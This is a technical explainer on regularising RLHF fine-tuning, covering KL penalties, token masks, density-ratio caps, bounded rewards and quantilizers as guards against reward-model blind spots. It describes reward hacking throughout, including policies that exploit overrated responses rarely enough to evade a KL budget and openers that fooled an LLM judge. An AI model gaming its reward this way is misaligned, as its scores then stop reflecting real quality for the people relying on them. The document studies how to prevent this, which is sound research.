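# Hard support constraints and soft divergence penalties for fine-tuned language models

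## What does a hard support constraint forbid that a soft penalty only makes costly?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model to produce responses that people prefer. Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, and it produces a response by drawing one token after another. In RLHF, developers collect pairs of responses that people have compared and use them to train a second network, the reward model, to score responses. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They measure how far it has moved from the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually a copy from just before this stage.

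A reward model learns from a finite number of comparisons, so its scores can be badly wrong on responses unlike those it was trained on. A blind spot is a set of responses that the reward model scores much higher than their true quality. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which the score came from a large language model that compared each output with a reference solution. The policy's outputs degenerated into openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no reasoning after them. The judge consistently gave these a positive reward, and even a lone colon could earn one. Researchers call the score used in training the proxy reward. They check it against a better measure, the gold reward. Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

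Developers can keep a policy out of the reward's blind spots in two ways. A soft penalty reduces the reward by more the further the policy moves from the reference policy. A hard support constraint forbids some outputs entirely and leaves the policy free to choose among the rest. The choice matters most when a learned model supplies the reward. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have no penalty towards a reference policy. He considers rewards from automatic verification much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models.

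### The KL penalty and its solution

The usual soft penalty rests on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, π for the policy, π_ref for the reference policy and r for the proxy reward. RLHF, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, formulate it, maximises

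E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The developer chooses the positive coefficient β. Both averages are over responses drawn from the policy, so the second is the reverse KL divergence. The bracket in the second average is the logarithm of the density ratio, which is the policy's probability for an output divided by the reference policy's probability for it. Because of the logarithm, the penalty on an output grows slowly as the ratio rises. Raising the output's probability to a thousand times the reference adds about 6.9β to the penalty each time the output occurs, and raising it another thousandfold adds the same amount again.

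The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over β, divided by Z(x). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a two-line proof. For any policy π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the unique maximizer. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

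Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z(x). He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the result to explain reward hacking in image generators, but it holds generally:

π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

A difference in reward thus produces an exponential difference in probability, which grows as β shrinks. When β is large, the policy stays close to the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference supports.

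### Why support needs a threshold

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The solution above has the same support as the reference policy, because it multiplies each reference probability by a positive finite number, which keeps zeros at zero and positive probabilities positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a reference with full support yields an optimum with full support, and treats this as an advantage of the penalty because the policy cannot collapse onto a few actions. In theory, therefore, the KL penalty already contains a support constraint, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that puts probability where the reference has none.

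That constraint rules nothing out in a language model. The network's last step, a softmax, exponentiates a number for each token and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that, unless something masks tokens out, every token therefore has positive probability, and so does every finite response that the generation rules permit. The reference policy's support includes gibberish and every blind spot. Training can make such a response common when its probability was negligible, without changing the literal support.

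A useful constraint therefore needs a cutoff. The thresholded support is the set of tokens or responses whose reference probability exceeds a small chosen value, such as 0.0001. A support constraint allows the policy to use only these, but it doesn't limit how the policy divides probability among them, so a token just above the cutoff may rise to near certainty.

### Three tokens

Suppose only three tokens can follow a prompt, and each completes the response. Token A is a dull answer with reference probability 0.7. Its true reward and its proxy reward, which is the reward model's score, are both 0. Token B is a good answer with reference probability 0.299999, and both its rewards are 1. Token C is a bad answer that the reward model overrates. Its reference probability is 0.000001, its true reward is −1, and its proxy reward is 5.

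With β = 0.25, the exponential factors are 1 for A, e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for B and e²⁰ ≈ 485 million for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.7, 16.4 and 485.2, so C has 485.2/502.2, or about 97%, of the probability. Doubling β to 0.5 reduces the factors for B and C to e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026. The weights become 0.7, 2.217 and 0.022, and C's probability falls to about 0.75%. But B's probability is only 75%, and most of the rest is on A, the dull answer.

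| Setting | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 30% | 0.0001% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| KL optimum, β = 1 | 46% | 54% | 0.01% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.5 | 24% | 75% | 0.75% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 4.86 | −0.93 |
| β = 0.25, tokens below 0.0001 masked | 4% | 96% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The jump occurs because the penalty for C is finite. A policy that always chose C would have a density ratio of a million, whose logarithm is 13.8, so the penalty would be 3.45 at β = 0.25 and 6.9 at β = 0.5. The proxy reward of 5 exceeds the first penalty but not the second. The penalty for any output with non-zero reference probability p is at most β · log(1/p), so a large enough error in the reward model will outweigh it.

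With C masked, the remaining weights at β = 0.25 are 0.7 and 16.4, so B gets 16.4/17.1, or about 96%, of the probability. The developer can then lower β further. At β = 0.1, the masked policy gives B about 99.99%, whereas the unmasked optimum gives almost everything to C. Without the mask, the developer has to use β both to deter C and to allow B, and no value in this example does both well. B's share never rises above about 79%, and the average true reward peaks near 0.76, at a β of roughly 0.45.

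The numbers were chosen to make the problem visible. If the reward model gave C a score of 2 instead of 5, the KL optimum at β = 0.25 would assign it a probability below 0.02%, and a mask would add almost nothing. The case for a hard rule depends on reward errors that are large compared with β · log(1/p). Such errors are far more plausible when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than any exponential decay would allow.

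He and colleagues object to the uniform penalty on similar grounds. They argue that only outputs with a spurious proxy reward need restraint, and that penalising the others slows learning for no benefit. Their KL penalty is still soft, but it applies only to images whose proxy rewards look anomalously high compared with the scores from two other reward models. They report that penalising roughly 10% of the samples was enough to prevent reward hacking in their image experiments. This method depends on the other two models not making the same errors as the proxy. A mask doesn't require other reward models, but it treats a low reference probability as if it were a sign of an unreliable score.

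### Truncation, ratio caps and behaviour support

The mask in the example is a form of truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Truncation is most familiar from text generation, where developers apply it to a finished model. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least some fraction of the most likely token's. Top-k with k = 2, top-p with p = 0.95 and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would all drop C and keep A and B. In other cases they can keep different tokens, because only min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most likely token's probability.

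A density-ratio cap leaves unlikely tokens available but limits how much training can promote them, because the density ratio may not exceed a fixed number for any output. With a cap of 10, C can never have a probability above 0.00001, however highly the reward model scores it, while B can rise almost to certainty, since that takes a ratio of only 3.3. The harm that C can do is then proportional to its reference probability, and a guarantee about the whole policy follows from this. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm in RLHF, also limits a ratio by clipping, but in the version used in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the ratio compares the policy with its own previous iterate. Drift can therefore accumulate. Seventy-six successive increases of 20% multiply a probability by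 about a million, which is enough to make C almost certain.

Behaviour support is based on the reward model's training data instead of the reference policy. Dai and colleagues start from the reward model's extrapolation error, which is its error on responses unlike those it was trained on. They define the behaviour policy as the next-token distribution of the training responses, and a token is supported in a given context if the behaviour policy gives it a probability above zero. This rule can admit tokens that a mask on the reference policy would exclude, and exclude tokens that the mask would admit. If the preference data contained C often, behaviour support would admit it despite its reference probability of one in a million, presumably on the view that the reward model had enough examples to score it properly. If the data never contained A, behaviour support would exclude it, even though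 it is the reference policy's most likely token. By definition, only tokens with a probability of exactly zero are excluded, but Dai and colleagues estimate the behaviour policy with a language-model head whose softmax also never outputs zero, so a working version needs a threshold too.

A ceiling on the total KL divergence is also a hard limit, but it limits an average over outputs, not any single output. Under a ceiling of 1, the three-token policy could still put about 9% on C. In practice, developers have tended to steer towards a target divergence instead of enforcing a ceiling. Lambert describes a controller, from the first application of RLHF to language models, that raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

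### Tokens and whole responses

In the example one token was the whole response, which hides the distinction between tokens and whole responses that matters for every hard rule. The soft penalty can be moved between these two levels fairly easily. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) states the improvement step for a generic context and outcome, which may be a prompt and a complete response or a history and the next token. (The anchor there is the policy that collected the data, not a frozen reference policy.) Liu and colleagues treat the entire response as one action to simplify their analysis, and note that PPO normally works with token probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of its density ratio is the sum of the token-level logarithms, and the token-level penalty terms add up to the penalty term for the response.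 The reward needs more care. A reward model usually scores a finished response, so at the token level r has to be the expected reward of the finished response given that token, not a score of the token itself.

A probability cutoff for tokens does not carry over to whole responses. In a response of 100 tokens, each with a reference probability of 0.5, every token is well above a cutoff of 0.0001, yet the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A fixed cutoff on whole responses would forbid nearly all long ones, so it would have to vary with length. A token-level rule avoids this and takes little compute to check, because the reference policy outputs all its next-token probabilities at each step. However, a response made entirely of permitted tokens can still be very strange, because small departures compound over its length. The openers from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*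 illustrate this. "Solution" is an ordinary way to begin an answer to a mathematics problem, but it is odd to stop there, so a token mask would help only if the reference policy gave the end-of-response token a probability below the cutoff at that point.

### When the rare token is the right answer

If C were instead an excellent answer with a true reward of 5, the reward model would have been right about it. The probabilities in the table would stay the same, because the objective does not include the true reward. But the average true reward of the KL optimum at β = 0.25 would rise from −0.93 to 4.86, while the masked policy's would stay at 0.96.

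Once the mask removes C, no reward can restore it. Training can't discover the mistake either, because a token with zero probability is never sampled and so never receives a score. Under the soft penalty, a higher reward would still raise C's probability. At β = 0.5, a proxy reward of 8 would raise it from less than 1% to about 75%. A density-ratio cap is nearly as severe as the mask in a single run, but C can recover if the reference policy is updated. He and colleagues periodically replace the reference policy with a recent snapshot of the policy in training. With a cap of 10, six such replacements would allow the full million-fold increase, but they would also allow it if C were the blind spot from before.

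The KL penalty also suppresses rare answers, so the mask gives up less than it might seem to. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, at every value of β. If C had the same reward as B, 1, B would remain 300,000 times as likely however weak the penalty. For C to overtake B, its proxy reward has to be higher by β times the logarithm of that factor, which is about 3.2 at β = 0.25. Compared with the soft penalty, the mask therefore mainly gives up outputs that are very unlikely under the reference policy and score far above the ordinary good answers. Blind spots like C also fit this description, and neither the reference probability nor the proxy reward distinguishes them from outputs that deserve their high scores.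 The choice between the soft penalty and the mask depends on which of these one expects to meet more often.

Wu and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how often a support constraint would exclude good answers. They compared reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning with verified rewards, allowing each model up to thousands of attempts per question. In six comparisons, with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the original model never solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the original model reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. Most of that gain seems to have come from producing more often the answers that the original model could already find, which a support constraint permits. However, the results are counted by question, and a solution that appears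 once in 2,048 attempts may well contain a token that a cutoff of 0.0001 would have removed. Among the exceptions, one 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics.

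## When does a KL penalty let a policy reach a blind spot?

At β = 0.25, the three-token policy put 97% of its probability on the answer that the reward model overrated. But a policy can exploit a blind spot by producing the overrated response only once in a hundred times, or once in a million, and imitating the reference policy otherwise. The KL penalty for this is small, but the average proxy reward can still rise a lot if the reward model overrates that response by enough.

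### The price of an exploit

Call the overrated response an exploit, and let q be its reference probability. Suppose a policy produces the exploit with probability α and otherwise samples from the reference policy. When α is small but much larger than q, the KL divergence is approximately

α log(α/q).

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. (The exact figure is lower by roughly α, because every other response becomes slightly less likely.) The penalty is β times this amount. Meanwhile the average proxy reward rises by αR, where R is the exploit's proxy reward minus the reference policy's average. Dividing both by α gives the condition under which the policy gains:

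R > β log(α/q).

The right-hand side is the penalty per unit of probability. For a policy that always uses the exploit, it equals the maximum penalty from before, β log(1/q), and it is lower for a policy that uses the exploit occasionally. Token C's R was 4.7. At β = 0.5, that is less than the penalty of 6.9 for always choosing C, but more than the penalty of 4.6 per unit of probability for choosing it 1% of the time. This is why C still got a share of about 0.75% at that β.

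Because log(1/q) adds up over tokens, long, unnatural exploits incur a large KL penalty. Always producing five particular tokens, each with a reference probability of 1/20, gives a KL divergence of about 15 nats. For 133 tokens with a probability of 1/20,000 each, the divergence is about 1,300 nats. A KL penalty therefore protects well against gibberish that the reward model slightly overrates, but poorly against short or fluent text that it badly overrates. In general, whether the policy reaches a blind spot depends on whether the reward model's largest errors grow faster than log(1/q) as the text becomes rarer.

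### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how rewards are distributed over responses from the reference policy. Let F(x) be the probability of a reward above x. The distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(sx) · F(x) grows without limit for every positive s. A policy that always scores above x can have a KL divergence of log(1/F(x)) from the reference policy, and when the distribution is heavy-tailed, this grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x.

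Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any target, however high, and any KL allowance, however small, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds the target and whose divergence from the first stays within the allowance. The proof constructs it by multiplying all the probabilities above a high level t by a common factor so that they add up to c/t, and scaling down the rest. The part above t then contributes at least (c/t) · t = c to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this bound goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the mean can rise by any amount.

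Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The average error is then 2, and errors above a level t average 2t. A policy that puts probability α = 5/t on errors above t adds about (5/t) · 2t = 10 to the average error.

| Level t | Probability α above t | Density ratio above t | Rise in average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 500 | 9.9 | 0.26 |
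| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 10.0 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 5,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.00007 |

Across the rows, the KL divergence falls as the density ratio rises. In the last row, the policy makes the extreme responses five million times as likely, but it still produces them only five times in a million, so they add little to the KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's outputs.

For a light-tailed distribution, by contrast, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the mean returns to its reference value as the divergence shrinks to zero (Theorem 2). For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a divergence of D nats can raise the mean by at most σ√(2D). With σ = 1, the 0.04 nats that raised the mean by 10 above would raise it by at most 0.28, and raising it by 10 would take at least 50 nats.

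Theorem 3 extends the first result to a language model that generates token by token. It assumes that each chosen token is appended to the text, that generation eventually stops, and that the reward depends only on the finished text. These assumptions describe RLHF fairly well. The proof multiplies the probability of each complete response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then works out the next-token probabilities that produce this new distribution. None of the first three theorems requires the error to be independent of the true reward.

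If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, the theorems together imply that some policies have a KL divergence close to zero, an arbitrarily high proxy reward and, by Theorem 2, a true reward close to the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" refers to a huge gain in proxy reward with no gain in quality, and typical responses need not get worse. In the example, at t = 1,000, 99.5% of the time the policy still answers as the reference policy would.

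The formula for the KL optimum also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because its constant Z(x), the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is infinite at every β. No best policy exists, since increasing t always gives a better one. A real model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards are bounded and not strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

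The theorems establish that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies, not a unique optimum. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow during training, which could allow the true reward to grow too. They are more pessimistic about steering towards a fixed KL target. In their toy model, a policy can vary how often it hacks the reward, how extreme the hacks are and how good its other responses are. Once the hacks score very highly, making them more extreme at the expense of the other responses' quality raises the proxy reward more than making them more extreme but less frequent. They therefore expect the true reward to be near the reference policy's level, but they have not proved or tested this.

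### Light-tailed errors and independence

By Theorem 4, the true reward of the KL optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Kwa and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the error must also be independent of the true reward, though the formal statement omits this condition.

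If the reward r is the true reward V plus an error X, the KL optimum weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. The true reward then has exactly the distribution that a perfect reward model would have produced at the same β. The error still adds to the KL divergence, because the policy also raises X, but it doesn't pull the policy away from good responses. This argument requires the average of exp(X/β) to be finite, which is true at every β for a Gaussian error and at no β for a heavy-tailed one.

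Kwa and colleagues think that independence probably fails in practice, and weaker conditions that look sufficient are not. In one of their examples, V is a standard Gaussian and the error averages zero at every level of V, but is nonzero only for V between −1 and 1, where its variance is 4. They use the example for a policy that keeps only responses above a reward threshold, a setting in which they also prove counterparts of the main theorems. The KL optimum also does badly in this example. As β falls, it concentrates on the band where large errors occur, and the average true reward levels off at 1 instead of growing without limit.

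Dependence between the true reward V and the proxy's error X can make training lower the true reward. When V and X are jointly Gaussian, the KL optimum changes the average true reward by (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β. Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their correlation is −0.8. The covariance is then −1.6, so at β = 1 the average true reward falls by 0.6 while the average proxy reward rises by 1.8. This happens even though V and X have light tails and the KL divergence is only 0.9 nats.

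Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study proxy errors that depend on the true reward, for a policy that keeps only responses above a rising proxy threshold. They prove that, in the Gaussian case, the true reward keeps rising if it has a larger variance than the error. The same condition is enough for the true reward to rise at the KL optimum, because the covariance between reward and error then can't be negative enough to outweigh the variance of the true reward. They also construct a heavy-tailed error that is largest where the true reward is lowest, so that stricter selection drives the true reward to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether optimising the measure is useless or harmful.

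The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found over-optimisation with small reward models in 2023. Kwa and colleagues again use dependence to reconcile this finding with Theorem 4. They suggest that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on the generated responses looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The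 generated responses are the more relevant test because the theorems concern rewards under the reference policy.

Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. The best input scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of −1339.70 under Llama. They calculate that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain about 0.026 in average reward.

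The paper's arithmetic contains two errors. It gives the divergence as α(log α − 1339.70), which would be −13.44, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. With a plus sign, 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1339.70) gives the stated 13.35. The paper also gives the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.019. The stated result is correct if the average reward was −0.3329. Neither error affects the conclusion, since with either value for the gain, the exploit's gain would exceed its KL penalty only at a β below about 0.002.

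The required KL divergence is so high because the input is gibberish. If it used all 133 tokens, each added about 10 nats on average, equivalent to a choice with a probability of roughly 1 in 24,000. The search maximised reward alone and did not look for exploits that were also likely. Short openers like those that fooled the LLM judge would require far less divergence. A smooth power law would probably show up in the 16,000 sampled responses, but an isolated exploit with a probability of one in a million, such as token C, probably wouldn't appear even once. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a tiny part of the space and cannot rule out heavy tails.

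Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, worked with toxicity scores for text from four language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index (which is positive for power-law tails) by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores confined between 0 and 1 looked heavy-tailed, but they looked light-tailed once Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale. Zhou considers the finding of Kwa and colleagues consistent with these corrected results, but notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a full tail model or test its stability. Even a reliable tail index of zero would not show that a distribution is light-tailed in the sense of Theorem 1, because a lognormal distribution has an index of zero and is heavy-tailed in that sense.

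In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also report that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like their training prompts. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to create them by raising the proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the result and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising with divergence, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties, which average a power of the density ratio instead of its logarithm, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. All the penalties used the same coefficient, and for a given policy these Rényi penalties are at least as large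 as the KL penalty, so part of the benefit may come from stronger regularisation overall.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. Under the KL penalty, the upper tail of the policy's rewards became heavier than a Gaussian's, and the gold reward again rose and then fell. The theorems concern the tail under the reference policy, not the attacking policy, but the result suggests that a light tail in ordinary samples is weak evidence of what a policy will find once it searches for errors.

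### Bounding the reward

Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The bound has to apply to the reward for each response. In their analysis, bounding only the average reward makes the problem worse, because once the average is near its ceiling, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing the KL divergence.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z(x) is at least 1, so the KL optimum never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion exploit stays rare. At β = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³, which is too large a bound to keep a short exploit rare. How well the KL penalty guards against a blind spot therefore depends on the size of the reward range relative to β.

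*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bounded reward and keeps the usual penalty. Its method, Preference As Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's response. With token A as the reference response, tokens A, B and C would get rewards of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.99. These rewards are closer together than the raw scores, so β has to be smaller too. At β = 0.05, the good answer B has about 98% of the probability and the blind spot C about 0.06%. The average true reward is 0.98, compared with at most 0.76 with the raw scores. At β = 0.02, however, C has 62% of the probability.

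Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO and compared several ways of shaping the reward. The table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for response length. The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

| Reward used in PPO | After one epoch | At the best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to running mean ± one standard deviation | 0.0% | 70.6% |
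| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

PAR prevented the collapse but did not improve the best checkpoint. Clipping to a running range failed completely, probably because the range rises with the policy's scores. PAR kept working through a second epoch of training, but rescaling did not. Fu and colleagues still expect reward hacking if training lasts long enough, and present PAR as a way to allow more time to stop early.

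The win rate also improved with either of two simpler changes, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 or lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward. However, these experiments don't isolate the effect of heavy tails. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the instability to PPO's critic, a network that predicts future reward and learns poorly from very large values. They saw no reward hacking with GRPO, a training algorithm that has no critic, even without a bound on the reward.

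A bound on rewards limits the size of the errors but doesn't correct the ranking of responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive a formula for the average true reward when proxy and true rewards are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy reverses the order of the best half of responses, the formula gives an average that starts at 0.5, peaks near 0.63 at a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats and then falls back towards 0.5. A proxy that ranks only the top 10% correctly does much better, and comes close to the ideal curve at moderate divergence. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also place the danger near the top of a bounded scale. They use "heavy-tailed" differently, for prompts where many responses score close to the maximum, and recommend choosing more cautiously among sampled responses for those prompts.

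Bounding the reward can also remove information that the policy needs. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, the agent has no reason to prefer an enormous gain to a large one. Likewise, if token C were an excellent answer, it would still get only 0.06% of the probability under PAR at β = 0.05.

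## What does a cap on the density ratio guarantee?

Bounding the reward limits how strongly a blind spot can attract the policy. A density-ratio cap limits how often the policy can use the blind spot, however highly the reward model scores it. Suppose the policy gives every response at most C times its reference probability. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. Let e⁺(y) equal e(y) when the reward model overrates y, and zero otherwise. Then

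E_π[e⁺] = Σ π(y) · e⁺(y)

≤ Σ C · π_ref(y) · e⁺(y) = C · E_ref[e⁺].

The sums run over all responses, and E_π and E_ref are averages over responses from the policy and the reference policy. The policy's average overrating is therefore at most C times the reference policy's, and its average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus C · E_ref[e⁺]. The proof uses only the cap and the fact that e⁺ is never negative, so it needs no assumption about tails, independence or the training algorithm. The same bound holds for any other quantity that is never negative. For example, if the reference policy reveals private data with probability 1 in 100,000, a policy with a cap of 100 reveals it with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

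In the three-token example, the reward model overrates only token C, by 6, so the reference policy's average overrating is 0.000006. A cap of 10 keeps the fine-tuned policy's average overrating at or below 0.00006, and the policy with the highest proxy reward under that cap has an average true reward of 0.99998. With a cap of 10,000, C's probability can't exceed 1% and the average true reward is still 0.98, compared with about 0.76 for the best KL penalty.

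A cap gives little protection against an exploit that the reference policy occasionally produces. At C = 100, any exploit with a reference probability of 1% or more can become certain. The bound also depends on E_ref[e⁺], which developers must estimate by comparing proxy and gold rewards on a sample of reference responses. Such a sample will usually miss very rare errors.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a cap

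In the earlier error distribution, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. The worst policy under a cap of C puts all its probability on the largest errors, each at C times its reference probability, so it covers only the top 1/C of the reference distribution. These are the errors above √C. Errors above any level average twice that level, so the policy's mean error is 2√C. At C = 100 the mean is 20, compared with 2 for the reference policy. The general bound is 200, which is quite loose here.

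This policy's density ratio is 100 for every response it can produce, so its KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. No policy with a cap of 100 can have a larger divergence. But a KL budget of 4.6 nats also allows policies with far higher ratios, such as the one in the earlier table with a ratio of five million. For this distribution, that budget puts no limit on the mean error.

When the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, a cap on the density ratio gives only a slightly tighter limit than a KL budget. A cap of 100 keeps the rise in the mean error below 2.67σ, and a KL budget of log 100 keeps it below 3.03σ. The cap's extra protection is mainly against heavy-tailed errors.

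### Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy of this kind, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a utility function, such as one that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction of the reference distribution, and samples from the remaining outputs in proportion to their reference probabilities. If it keeps the top 1%, each remaining output becomes 100 times as likely, so C = 100. No policy under the same cap has a higher average proxy reward, because the best outputs are already at the cap and moving probability away from them would shift it to lower-scoring outputs.

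Developers can approximate a quantilizer without training by drawing 1,000 responses from the reference policy, scoring them, and returning one of the ten best at random. The density ratio of this procedure is at most 1,000/10 = 100.

Best-of-N sampling is simpler and much more common. It draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a response y only if one of the N draws is y, which has probability at most N · π_ref(y), so the density ratio is at most N. If the proxy ranked responses only by the error in the example above, best-of-100 would have a mean error of about 17.7, a little under the limit of 20. For normally distributed rewards, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the standard result that the best of N draws is on average at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. At N = 100, this bound is again 3.03.

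### When a looser cap stops helping

A cap limits the damage from errors, but it doesn't ensure that the true reward improves. Kwa and colleagues prove two relevant results, Theorems 5 and 6, about a policy that keeps only responses with a proxy reward of at least t. This policy is a quantilizer whose cap is one divided by the probability that a reference response scores at least t, so raising t loosens the cap. As before, the proxy reward is the true reward V plus an error X, and here V and X are independent.

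Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires V to have a finite mean and X to be subexponential. Subexponential means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high threshold, because one extreme value nearly always accounts for such a large sum. X must also have a heavier tail than V, by enough that t^p · Pr(V > t)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1. Under these conditions, the policy's average true reward returns to the reference policy's average as t grows.

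Theorem 6 applies when the error X has a very light tail, meaning that Pr(X > t + 1)/Pr(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, and the true reward V has a finite mean but no upper limit. The average true reward then grows without limit. A Gaussian error meets the tail condition.

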